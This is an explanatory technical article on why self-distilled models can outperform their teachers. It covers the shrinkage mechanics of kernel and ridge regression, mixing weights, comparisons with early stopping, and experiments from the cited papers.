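# Why self-distilled students outperform their teachers: the theoretical explanations and their evidence

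## What self-distillation is and why its gains are puzzling

In self-distillation, a machine learning model learns from the predictions of an earlier model with the same architecture. The earlier model, the *teacher*, learns from labelled examples. The new model, the *student*, starts from fresh parameters and learns from the teacher's predictions on the same examples, usually alongside the original labels. The student is often more accurate than the teacher on examples outside the training set. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) reports gains of 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points for image classifiers.

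Self-distillation grew out of knowledge distillation, a way of compressing a large model into a small one. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers and language models, then distilled each into a student with an identical architecture instead of a smaller one, starting from a new random seed. The students consistently had lower validation error than their teachers.

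### Labels, temperature and the mixed loss

A *hard label* is a single class. A *soft label* is a probability for every class, which is what a classifier normally produces. Take a photograph of a BMW and three possible classes: car, garbage truck and carrot. The comparison comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name; the numbers below are invented. A network ends with one raw score per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

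q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, normally 1. Logits of 6, 2 and −2 give these targets:

| Target | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Soft label, T = 4 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A higher temperature keeps the classes in the same order but makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. Hinton and colleagues used the same high temperature for both models while training the student, then set the student back to T = 1.

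The student minimizes a weighted sum of two losses,

ξ · ℓ(teacher's prediction, student's prediction) + (1 − ξ) · ℓ(original label, student's prediction)

where ℓ is a measure of mismatch such as squared error or cross-entropy. The *mixing weight* ξ sets how much the teacher counts. At ξ = 0 the teacher drops out and the student merely repeats the teacher's own training. At ξ = 1 the original labels drop out, and this is *pure distillation*. Practitioners normally keep ξ between 0 and 1, though theorists also study values outside that range, where one of the two terms has a negative weight. One pass of the procedure is a *round*; in the next round the student becomes the teacher. Furlanello and colleagues ran several rounds with one family of image networks and found diminishing returns.

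### The puzzle

Pham and colleagues point out that teacher and student have the same training data, the same capacity and, apart from a few settings, the same training algorithm. Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent, so the teacher could have represented any function the student learns. The teacher's predictions also add no outside facts, since they derive entirely from data the student already has. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) called the gains a mystery because the process "does not receive any new information about the task".

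The gains are puzzling only for self-distillation in the older sense. Since 2026, researchers on language models have often used the term for a setup in which a version of the student gets extra information, such as a solution or feedback, and acts as the teacher, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), for instance, the teacher and student share all their parameters, but only the teacher's input includes the reference solution, so the teacher has information that the student lacks.

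The oldest explanation of why distillation works does not resolve the puzzle. Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers are informative because their ratios reflect how it generalizes. For example, an image of a BMW is very unlikely to be a garbage truck, but it is even less likely to be a carrot. Later authors call this information *dark knowledge*. The evidence came from compressing a large network into a smaller one. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large and heavily regularized network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network without regularization made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single offset for that class, the student still recognized 98.6% of the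 3s in the test set, because the soft labels on other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like.

Dark knowledge is a good explanation of why distillation works for compression. The large teacher has found structure that the small student fails to find from hard labels alone, and the soft labels pass some of it on, bringing the student's accuracy closer to the teacher's. When the two models are the same size, however, the student could have found the same structure from the same hard labels. Das and Sanghavi (2023) therefore remark in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* that one would expect dark knowledge to be of very limited use, if any. In addition, a student with perfect *fidelity*, whose predictions matched the teacher's everywhere, would make exactly the teacher's mistakes, so any gain over the teacher must come from examples on which the two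 disagree.

A speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues falls between compression and self-distillation. They trained a student on the averaged predictions of ten networks, each with the same architecture as the student. The student classified 60.8% of audio frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network trained on labels and 61.1% for the ten networks together. It therefore did better than a label-trained network of the same size, but its teacher was more accurate than that network, and the student remained slightly less accurate than its teacher.

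### Why there is no contradiction

A model can represent many functions that fit the same finite training set, and the learning algorithm selects among them through its penalties, stopping time and architecture. This tendency to select some functions over others is the algorithm's *inductive bias*. The teacher's predictions on the training examples are therefore the original labels as modified by this bias.

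Suppose that one photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", among hundreds of similar photographs with the correct label. A teacher that does not fit every label exactly may give this photograph a probability of 0.6 for cat. The student then trains on a target that is closer to the truth than the original label. The correction comes from the other cat photographs and from the algorithm's tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it adds no new information. But the student's target now includes this correction, and training the student applies the same tendency again. If S is the operation that turns training labels y into fitted predictions, the teacher computes S(y) and the student in pure distillation computes S(S(y)).

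If a teacher's predictions reproduced the labels exactly, S(y) would equal y, and only the randomness of training could make the student differ from the teacher. Applying the same preference a second time helps if the first application was too weak for the task, but it can also remove real structure, so a gain is not guaranteed.

### Three different claims of success

The claim that a student "outperforms" can mean that it does better than its own teacher, the same model trained directly on labels, or the best teacher that careful tuning could have produced.

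In compression, the baseline is the small model trained on labels, and the student does not have to beat the large teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is itself a model of the student's size trained on labels, so beating the teacher is nearly the same as beating label training, apart from the random seed and the compute used by an extra training run. The two differ again when the teacher is smaller than the student, because a large student may easily beat a small teacher and yet do worse than it would have done with the original labels. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) cites a finding by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that, given enough data, a student with an optimally chosen teacher does not outperform the same model trained on labels.

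A well-tuned teacher is the hardest to beat. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) note in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* that ξ = 0 gives back the teacher, so a student with the best possible ξ can never do worse. Beating the teacher is therefore a modest achievement, since the teacher may have been poorly tuned and distillation may have corrected for that. Published results for neural networks give reason to suspect poor tuning. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, Pham and colleagues list students from three earlier papers with accuracies of 81.3%, 85% and 94.21%, each above its own teacher. Their own teacher, a smaller network trained more carefully on labels alone, reached 95.56%. Its student still reached 95.84%, which suggests that poor tuning does not explain all of the gain, although the teacher may not have been tuned as well as possible.

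### Bias, variance and shrinkage

A model with an exact solution is the easiest place to see how applying the same preference a second time can reduce error. Suppose the training labels were drawn many times, each time with new random errors, and the model were fitted to each set. *Bias* is the gap between the average fit and the truth, and *variance* measures how far the individual fits scatter around their average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

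Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖², where X is the matrix of training inputs, y is the vector of labels, and λ is the *ridge penalty*. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), ridge regression adds a small amount of bias but can substantially reduce variance.

The penalty acts separately along each eigenvector of the matrix XXᵀ, which records how similar every pair of training examples is. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the training set, and its eigenvalue d measures how strongly the inputs vary along that pattern. Any list of labels is a sum of such patterns, and of each one the ridge fit keeps the fraction

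s = d / (d + λ)

This is the *shrinkage factor*, which *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives by writing d as the square of a singular value of X. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes that shrinkage increases from the strongest principal component to the weakest. With λ = 1, a strong direction with d = 9 keeps 0.9 of its label signal, and a weak one with d = 1/9 keeps 0.1. Kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved functions, replaces XXᵀ with a matrix of similarities computed by a chosen formula, the kernel. The shrinkage factor has the same form in kernel ridge regression, and Mobahi and colleagues built their analysis on it.

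In pure distillation with the same λ, the student receives labels that the teacher has already shrunk and multiplies them by s again. The strong direction goes from 0.9 to 0.81 and the weak one from 0.1 to 0.01. The unevenness matters because shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor would not change which class scores highest. A single larger penalty has a different effect from distillation. Raising λ to about 2.1 would also bring the strong direction down to 0.81, but the weak one would keep 0.05, five times as much as after distillation. So even in this simple model, it isn't obvious how the student compares with the best-tuned teacher.

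Whether the extra shrinkage helps depends on the label noise. Suppose the true signal along the strong direction is 1 and label noise adds variance v to its estimate. A fit that keeps a fraction s of that estimate has squared bias (1 − s)² and variance s²v. Reducing s from 0.9 to 0.81 lowers the expected squared error from 0.82 to 0.69 when v = 1, but raises it from 0.018 to 0.043 when v = 0.01. Intermediate values of ξ give intermediate shrinkage. Das and Sanghavi proved that, as ξ rises from 0 to 1, the bias of the student's coefficients grows and their variance due to label noise falls.

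### The competing explanations

Ridge regression has no hidden layers and only one solution for each λ, so it cannot settle what happens in a neural network. Researchers have proposed six main mechanisms:

- Uneven regularization: each round shrinks the weak directions of the data most, which at first reduces overfitting.
- Averaging of label noise: the teacher's prediction for one example draws on the labels of similar examples, so random errors partly cancel before the student trains.
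- Multi-view features: a class has several features that each suffice to identify it, the teacher picks up only some of them, and the student acquires those as well as others of its own.
- Informative soft labels: the teacher's probabilities convey which classes resemble each other, or how much weight each example deserves.
- Flatter minima: distillation steers the student to a solution around which the training loss rises slowly, and such solutions tend to do better on new data.
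- Easier optimization: the student heads for the same solution as a model trained on labels but gets there faster, because the teacher's predictions remove label noise from the training steps.

Some of these explanations are compatible. In ridge regression, for example, shrinking the weak directions suppresses label noise. The optimization explanation is harder to combine with the others. Xie and colleagues, who defend it for two simple families of models, present it as an alternative to the view that distillation yields a better final model. If they are right, a distilled student's advantage over a model trained on labels should disappear once both have trained for long enough.

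## Exact solutions in kernel regression: repeated self-distillation shrinks weak directions most

Uneven regularization is easiest to study in kernel ridge regression, where an exact formula gives the effect of any number of rounds of self-distillation. Mobahi and colleagues derived the effect when the penalty λ changes between rounds. The algebra is simpler when λ is fixed, and their main conclusion still holds.

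### The same penalty in every round

Let K be the kernel's matrix of similarities and I the identity matrix. A teacher trained on labels y makes these predictions on its training examples:

S(y) = K(K + λI)⁻¹y

Let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of K and d₁, d₂, … their eigenvalues. The labels are y = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …, where zᵢ is their component along vᵢ. Applying (K + λI)⁻¹ to vᵢ divides it by dᵢ + λ, and applying K then multiplies it by dᵢ. The teacher's predictions therefore shrink each zᵢ to sᵢzᵢ, where sᵢ = dᵢ/(dᵢ + λ) is the shrinkage factor.

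In pure distillation the student has the same K and the same eigenvectors, so its fit multiplies each component by sᵢ once more. After t rounds there have been t + 1 fits, counting the teacher's, and the fraction of the original signal that remains is

(dᵢ / (dᵢ + λ))^(t+1)

Predictions for new inputs shrink in the same way because they are weighted sums of fixed basis functions, one for each eigenvector, and the weights contain the same powers.

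Take eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 with λ = 1:

| Model | d = 10 | d = 1 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| Student after one round | 0.826 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Student after two rounds | 0.751 | 0.125 | 0.0008 |
| Single ridge fit, λ = 2.1 | 0.826 | 0.323 | 0.045 |

As before, a larger λ that matches the student along the strongest direction keeps too much of the weakest, and no other λ reproduces the student either. The fraction the teacher keeps of the strongest direction is 10 times the fraction it keeps of the weakest. This ratio rises to 100 for the one-round student and 1,000 for the two-round student. For a single ridge fit, this ratio always stays below the ratio of the eigenvalues, which is 100 here, and approaches that limit only as λ goes to infinity and the predictions go to zero.

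A single ridge fit can reproduce the student only if the kernel also changes. Mobahi and colleagues give a formula for the new kernel's eigenvalues. In the example, one round of self-distillation at λ = 1 is equivalent to one ordinary fit at λ = 1 with the eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1 replaced by 4.76, 0.33 and 0.008. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) places repeated self-distillation, alongside ridge regression, in a family that statisticians have long studied, whose members differ only in the function they apply to the eigenvalues.

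### A fixed training error instead of a fixed penalty

Mobahi and colleagues fix a tolerance ε for the training error instead of fixing λ. Among all functions whose mean squared error on the training labels is at most ε, their learner picks the one that minimizes a regularizer, for instance the smoothest. They do this because people who train large models can usually choose the training loss at which to stop, but it is unclear which λ corresponds to a given stopping point.

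The solution is still a kernel ridge fit, with λ set so that the training error comes out at exactly ε. Along each eigenvector the fit misses the fraction λ/(dᵢ + λ) of the signal, so for n training examples λ has to satisfy

(1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ λ/(dᵢ + λ))² = ε

The left side grows with λ and with the size of the labels. Every round makes the labels smaller while ε stays fixed, so λ has to rise. Each round therefore shrinks the signal by more than the round before.

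Suppose the labels have strengths 3, 1 and 1 along the three eigenvectors of the example, and that ε is about 0.38, which gives the teacher λ = 1. The first round needs λ ≈ 5.6 and the second λ ≈ 15.8. After two rounds the student keeps 23% of the strongest direction and less than half a percent of the others. In the third round the labels are so small that predicting zero everywhere is within the tolerance. Zero is also the smoothest function, so this round and every later one return zero. Mobahi and colleagues call this collapse, and in their setup it always happens eventually.

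They also prove that collapse cannot come too soon. Write r for ‖y‖/√(nε), the size of the labels relative to the tolerance, and κ for the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. At least (r − 1)/κ rounds are possible before collapse. Within that number of rounds, take any two eigenvalues with d_k > d_j. After t fits, the fraction kept along the stronger direction divided by the fraction kept along the weaker one is at least

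((r − 1 + d_min/d_j) / (r − 1 + d_min/d_k))^t

The expression in brackets is greater than 1, so the guaranteed unevenness grows with every fit. A further theorem shows that the largest unevenness the bound can guarantee before collapse is greater when ε is small. Each round then changes less, but many more rounds are possible before collapse. At ε = 0 the effect vanishes, because the teacher reproduces its labels exactly and so does every student after it.

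These theorems establish the direction of the effect much better than its size. In the example above, the formula guarantees only 0.02 rounds, although two are possible. As ε approaches zero, the guaranteed ratio between neighbouring directions approaches about 1.0009 for these eigenvalues, barely above 1, which would mean no unevenness. Mobahi and colleagues describe the result as sparsity, meaning that the student uses fewer and fewer basis functions. As a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper pointed out, that term slightly overstates the result, because the other coefficients become small, not zero.

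### Why a few rounds help and more rounds hurt

The first rounds mostly remove what the teacher should not have fitted. Suppose the true signal in the three-direction example has strengths 2, 0.5 and 0, and label noise adds a variance of 1 along each direction. With λ = 1 in every round, the expected squared errors are:

| Rounds | d = 10 | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
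| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Infinitely many | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Most of the gain in the first round comes from the middle direction, where noise outweighs signal. By the fourth round, almost no noise remains in that direction, the student has lost more than a third of the strong signal, and it performs worse than the teacher. With cleaner labels, the decline would start sooner, possibly in the first round.

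Mobahi and colleagues give a similar demonstration by fitting a curve. They took 11 evenly spaced points from one period of a sine wave, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and penalized curvature in the fit. The teacher's curve was too wiggly. Repeated distillation first brought it closer to the sine wave, then flattened it too much, and the solution collapsed after three rounds.

Another reviewer of Mobahi and colleagues' paper objected that distillation is unnecessary because it is easier to set the regularization properly in the first place. The objection holds in the example, where a single ridge fit with λ of about 2.8 has a total error of 1.008, against 1.007 for the best student. No single λ can produce the student's pattern of shrinkage, but here that pattern barely lowers the error. It would help more if the useful signal lay entirely in the strong directions and less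 if the weak ones carried some of it.

The theory also does not prove that accuracy improves in general. Mobahi and colleagues show that each round lowers the Rademacher complexity of the equivalent kernel, a measure of how well the available functions can fit random labels. Lower complexity tightens the standard bounds on how far test error can exceed training error. But training error on the original labels also rises, and they do not show which change is larger.

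### Keeping some weight on the original labels

The analysis so far assumes pure distillation. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, extended it to the mixed loss, with a fixed λ. With squared error, a mixed loss is equivalent to training on mixed labels: ξ times the previous model's predictions plus 1 − ξ times the original labels. If the previous model kept a fraction b of the signal along some eigenvector, the next one keeps

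b_new = s(ξb + 1 − ξ)

At ξ = 1 this is the repeated multiplication by s that drives everything to zero. For any smaller ξ, each round puts some of the original signal back. The fraction kept still falls from round to round, but it settles at the value where b_new equals b:

b = d / (d + λ/(1 − ξ))

This is the shrinkage factor of ordinary kernel ridge regression with penalty λ/(1 − ξ). Infinitely many rounds are equivalent to a single fit with twice the penalty at ξ = 0.5 and four times the penalty at ξ = 0.75.

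Including the original labels in the training targets also limits how uneven the shrinkage becomes. With ξ = 0.5 and the same eigenvalues as before, the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions rises from 10 for the teacher to 17.5 after one round and 17.8 after two, then falls to 17.5 in the limit. Under pure distillation, it was 100 after one round and 1,000 after two. Borup and Andersen prove that the ratio grows every round only at ξ = 1. For intermediate values, they give a condition that determines whether the next round raises or lowers it.

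So self-distillation differs from a larger λ after a finite number of rounds, but with a fixed ξ below 1, repeated rounds converge to a model that a single ridge fit could have produced. In a noisy sine-wave example similar to the earlier one, Borup and Andersen found that with ξ = 0.75 the student had nearly reached this limit after six fits. Changing ξ between rounds can also avoid collapse. Dang and colleagues proved for ridge regression that if each round uses the best possible ξ, more rounds never increase the expected error.

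### Early stopping

Stopping a network's training early also favours the strong directions, which raises the question of whether distillation adds anything. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?*, argued that early stopping is the main thing that makes distillation work. Their analysis relies on the neural tangent kernel, a kernel computed from a network's gradients. For extremely wide networks this kernel stays constant during training, and training with squared loss becomes a form of kernel regression. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηd, where η is the step size. If the network's predictions start at zero, then after T steps it has learned the fraction

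1 − (1 − ηd)^T

With η = 0.01 and eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1, a network stopped after 17 steps has learned 83.3%, 15.7% and 1.7% of the three components. If training continues, all three percentages approach 100% and the network reproduces its labels, including their noise. Dong and colleagues conclude that a network large enough to memorize its labels provides no dark knowledge unless its training stops early.

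To test this, they trained a large image classifier for 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, and distilled each version into a small five-layer network. The 80-epoch teacher produced the best student, even though the teacher showed no sign of overfitting with longer training. This supports the claim that a teacher can fit its labels too closely to be useful. Because the student was smaller than the teacher, however, the experiment does not show that the same stopping point would be best for a student the same size as its teacher.

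Mobahi and colleagues argue that early stopping has the opposite effect to distillation, which seems to contradict this, but the disagreement is mostly about what "early stopping" means. They use it to mean a larger tolerance ε, which amounts to a larger λ in a single fit. They set aside the more common meaning, fewer steps of gradient descent, because their analysis does not depend on the optimizer. In the example, 17 steps of gradient descent shrink the two weaker directions more than a ridge fit with λ = 2.1 does, but the result is closer than the ridge fit to the one-round student only along the weakest direction. Repeated pure distillation can favour the strongest direction over the weakest by more than the ratio of their eigenvalues, whereas early stopping in either sense cannot, provided any gradient descent steps are small.

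Dong and colleagues also thought that distillation could do more than early stopping, but unlike ordinary self-distillation, their method works within a single training run. The targets at each step mix the original labels with the network's current predictions, and the weight on the predictions rises towards 1. The algorithm sharpens the predictions before mixing them in. In the two-class version they analysed, it turns every sufficiently confident prediction into +1 or −1. This restores the magnitude lost to shrinkage, so the targets do not fade to zero as they do in pure kernel distillation. Dong and colleagues proved that a wide enough two-layer network trained this way converges to the true labels if the examples form tight clusters, each with a single true class, and fewer than half the labels in every cluster are wrong.

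In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with deliberately corrupted labels, the method reached a test accuracy of 90.82% at 40% label noise and 73.91% at 80%, compared with 87.62% and 67.92% for the best of the other noise-robust methods tested. None of those other methods was an ordinary network stopped at its best epoch, so the results don't show how much of the advantage early stopping alone would have given.

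### Tests on neural networks

To check whether networks follow the kernel pattern, Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten consecutive rounds of pure distillation with ResNet-50, a standard image network. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and repeated every chain of rounds ten times from random starting weights. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while test accuracy rose and then declined. They found the same pattern with cross-entropy, which the theory does not cover, and got similar results when they repeated the squared-loss experiment on CIFAR-100 using VGG-16, an older network.

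They also compared distillation directly with early stopping. After each round, they recorded the student's loss on the original training labels, then trained new networks from scratch and stopped them when they reached the same loss. The two sets of networks had different test accuracies. Unlike the theoretical argument about ε, this experiment involves stopping gradient descent early, so it is better evidence that distillation is not simply equivalent to early stopping.

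The theory predicts a rise and then a fall in test accuracy, but this pattern is not very specific evidence for it. Any process that first removed noise and later lost useful information would produce the same pattern. The networks' training loss on the original labels also fell in the early rounds before it rose, which conflicts with Mobahi and colleagues' kernel formula. In the kernel model, each round moves the predictions further from the original labels along every eigenvector, so this loss should rise from the start. Mobahi and colleagues take the initial fall as a sign that distillation regularizes differently from early stopping.

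They also report a result that the formula does not cover. When they replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely class, the students still improved. They found this surprising because the teacher had nearly memorized the training set and only a small fraction of the labels changed. They suggest a connection with learning from noisy labels. Shrinking the soft labels cannot directly cause this improvement, because picking the top class discards their magnitudes.

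Borup and Andersen tested the mixing weight ξ by training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with squared error and four random seeds. They compared ten fixed values, from 0.1 to 1, with a value re-estimated each round using a method adapted from their kernel formula. The estimated weights did about as well as the best fixed one and took far fewer training runs to find, so the kernel calculation is useful for tuning even where its assumptions fail. However, all the validation accuracies were between about 77% and 85%, well below those of Pham and colleagues, and a poorly tuned network has more to gain from extra regularization.

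The larger gap between theory and practice is that a kernel's features are fixed before training, while networks of ordinary width change their features as they learn. A kernel student can only reweight its teacher's basis functions, so the formula cannot describe a student that gains by learning a feature its teacher missed. The neural tangent kernel justifies comparing networks to kernels only when the networks are extremely wide, and a NeurIPS reviewer called this link weak. Whether neural tangent kernels gain from distillation in practice is a separate experimental question.

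## Ridge regression results on when the student beats the teacher

More regularization does not necessarily make a student more accurate. For ridge regression, Dang and colleagues found exactly when a student can have a lower squared error than its teacher. Their result holds for any training set and test distribution, provided that the teacher and student use the same λ.

### The student as a mix of two models

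As in kernel regression, the student fits the mixed labels (1 − ξ)y + ξŷ, where ŷ stands for the teacher's predictions on the training examples. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so fitting a weighted sum of two sets of labels gives the same weighted sum of the two fits. For any input x, therefore,

student(x) = (1 − ξ) · teacher(x) + ξ · pure(x)

where pure(x) is the prediction of a student trained by pure distillation. Changing ξ moves the student along a straight line through two fixed models, and finding the best ξ requires no further training.

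Three averages over the test examples determine the best point on the line:

- R is the teacher's mean squared error, or *risk*.
- C is the average product of the teacher's error and the purely distilled student's error on the same example.
- D is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. It equals R + R_pd − 2C, where R_pd is the risk of the purely distilled student.

Expanding the square gives the student's risk at any ξ:

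R − 2ξ(R − C) + ξ²D

This is a parabola in ξ. Provided the two models differ, so that D is above zero, its lowest point is at

ξ* = (R − C) / D

and the risk there is R − (R − C)²/D.

Suppose the teacher's risk is 1.0, the purely distilled student's is 0.95, and C is 0.9. Then D = 1.0 + 0.95 − 1.8 = 0.15 and ξ* = 0.1/0.15 ≈ 0.67. The best student has a risk of 1.0 − 0.01/0.15 ≈ 0.933, which is lower than the risk of either the teacher or the purely distilled student. Those two models' errors are strongly correlated but not identical, so they partly cancel when the models are mixed. The formula also implies that pure distillation beats the teacher exactly when ξ* is greater than ½.

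### Why the best weight can be negative

ξ* is negative whenever C is greater than R. To find out when that happens, Dang and colleagues compared distillation with a small change in λ. Along an eigenvector with shrinkage factor s = d/(d + λ), the purely distilled student keeps s² of the signal, so the teacher keeps more by

s − s² = dλ/(d + λ)² = −λ · ds/dλ

The derivative on the right is the rate at which s changes as λ rises. The equation holds along every eigenvector at once, so a small step from the teacher towards the purely distilled student has the same effect as a small increase in λ. To a first approximation, setting ξ to 0.01 is the same as raising λ by 1%.

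If R′(λ) is the slope of the teacher's risk as λ increases, it follows that R − C = −λR′(λ)/2, and therefore

ξ* = −λR′(λ) / (2D)

In the example above, R − C = 0.1 means that raising λ by 1% would lower the teacher's risk by about 0.002. The teacher is under-regularized, and a positive ξ adds some of the missing regularization. For an over-regularized teacher, the slope of the risk curve is positive and ξ* is negative. Where the curve is flat, including at the best λ, ξ* is zero and the best student is identical to the teacher.

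A negative ξ makes the student's targets overshoot the original labels. At ξ = −1 the targets are 2y − ŷ, which adds the teacher's residuals to the labels. If the labels have a component of 10 along some eigenvector and the teacher shrinks it to 6, the student's target is 14. Shrinking that by the same factor of 0.6 gives 8.4, which undoes some of the teacher's excess shrinkage. The loss still has a single minimum because the two weights sum to 1. If ξ is restricted to the usual range from 0 to 1, the best choice for an over-regularized teacher is ξ = 0, which gives no gain. ξ* can also exceed 1, for instance when the labels are very noisy.

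The same derivation works for kernel ridge regression, but it depends on the student seeing the same inputs as the teacher. Dang and colleagues studied a student that instead learns from the teacher's predictions on an equal number of new, unlabeled inputs. They then mixed the student's predictions with the teacher's. They proved that using new inputs in this way never does better than reusing the original ones when the dataset is large, the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the signal is spread evenly over them.

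### Repairing the teacher and beating the best one

Much of the gain in these results comes from correcting a poorly chosen λ. Formulas from Dang and colleagues for very large datasets show that one round of distillation can correct a mild mistake almost completely, but not a severe one. In an example where the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, there are five training examples per feature, and the squared length of the true coefficients is twice the noise variance, a teacher with almost no penalty has a risk 2.7% above that of the best-tuned ridge regression. Its best student comes within 0.01% of that optimum. A teacher with an enormous penalty predicts almost zero everywhere and has a risk 147% above the optimum, and its student's risk is still 20% above.

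No student can beat the best-tuned ridge regression in this setting. A student can in other settings, but only if its own teacher is not the best-tuned ridge fit. As ξ varies, the student moves along a straight line, while the ridge fits for different values of λ form a curve. The line touches the curve at the teacher and then generally leaves it, so it contains models that no λ can produce. For example, setting ξ = −2 changes the teacher's shrinkage factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 to 1, 1.125 and 1.08. The student then amplifies the signal in two of the three directions, and most in the middle one, whereas a ridge fit with a positive penalty shrinks every direction and shrinks the strongest one least.

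Dang and colleagues also give a test for whether such models help. Let λ* be the teacher's best penalty and R″ the curvature of its risk there. If

D < (λ*)² R″(λ*) / 2

then the best student's risk falls as λ moves away from λ*, even though the teacher's risk rises. A deliberately mistuned teacher therefore has a student that beats the best-tuned teacher. They checked this on four datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training examples | Features | Can a student beat the best-tuned teacher? |
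|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogFeedback | Comments on a blog post in the next 24 hours | 2,619 | 280 | Yes |
| Air Quality | Nitrogen dioxide in an Italian city | 5,175 | 8 | Yes |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | 398 | 99 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Image class | 2,000 | 512 | No |

The curvature test was correct each time. For CIFAR-10, the features came from the last layer of a ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and only the ridge regression on top was trained on CIFAR-10. Distillation improved on badly tuned teachers there too, but the best student was no better than the best teacher.

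The experiments are weaker evidence for the gain itself, because Dang and colleagues computed ξ* from the test data. A weight chosen that way cannot make the student worse than its teacher on those data. Their method for estimating ξ* from the training data alone provides a fairer test. It estimates R, R_pd and C from the two models' training errors, which it first enlarges to account for how closely each model could fit its labels. They proved that the estimate converges to the true ξ* as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. On the real datasets, the estimated risk of the best student was close to its test risk, and the method correctly gave negative weights for over-regularized teachers.

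### How much repeated rounds can add

With one round and a given λ, the student has one adjustable weight, ξ, and each further round adds another. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, studied how much these extra weights can reduce *excess risk*, the error beyond the unavoidable label noise. They measured it at the training inputs.

If every round uses the same λ, the student after k rounds is a weighted sum of k + 1 models. Along any eigenvector these models keep the fractions s, s², s³ and so on, and the weights sum to 1. By choosing the weights, one can bend the shrinkage curve into almost any shape. If the true signal along an eigenvector has strength z and label noise adds variance v, the best fraction to keep is

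z² / (z² + v)

Pareek and colleagues proved that r rounds are enough to reach this fraction along every eigenvector, where r is the rank of the training inputs (the number of eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues). The nonzero eigenvalues must all be different, because the student necessarily treats directions with equal eigenvalues alike.

The gain over tuned ridge regression depends on where the signal lies. The largest gain found occurs when all of the signal lies along a single eigenvector. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the signal has strength 10 along the strongest direction and none along the others, and v = 1. A ridge fit must keep nearly all of the strongest direction, and because the eigenvalues are similar, it also keeps nearly all of the noise in the other two. Its lowest possible excess risk is about 2.89. Three well-chosen rounds of self-distillation reduce this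 to 0.99 by completely removing the two directions that contain only noise.

Pareek and colleagues proved that this pattern extends to any rank r. On some problems, every ridge fit has an excess risk of at least 0.98r times the ratio of the noise variance to the number of examples, while r rounds of self-distillation bring the excess risk down to that ratio or less. They also claim an advantage of order r over a single round, but the constant in that bound is so small that it guarantees an advantage only when r is above about 517.

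The gain vanishes in two cases. If all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, neither ridge regression nor distillation can treat the directions differently. If the true coefficients are equally large along every eigenvector, the best fractions are those of a ridge fit with a suitable λ. In intermediate cases, the gain may be very small. In the earlier example with signal strengths of 2, 0.5 and 0, the best possible error is 1.000, compared with 1.008 for tuned ridge regression.

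Large gains can also require extreme weights. To remove the two noisy directions in the example with λ = 1, the student must combine its four models with weights of about 570, −3,053, 5,186 and −2,702. Pareek and colleagues found in simulations that the best values of ξ grow as the eigenvalues get closer together. When such weights have to be estimated from data, the estimates must be very accurate.

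For real datasets, Pareek and colleagues chose the weights using a validation set. The risk after one round is a parabola in ξ, so training students at ξ = −1, 0 and 1 is enough to locate its minimum, and they extended the method to two rounds. On the Air Quality data, tuned ridge regression had a mean squared test error of 2.01. One round of distillation reduced it to 1.99, and two rounds reduced it to 1.06, 47% below ridge. Two rounds also gave the lowest error on Airfoil, a dataset on airfoil noise. Distillation gave no improvement on a third dataset, on household appliance energy use.

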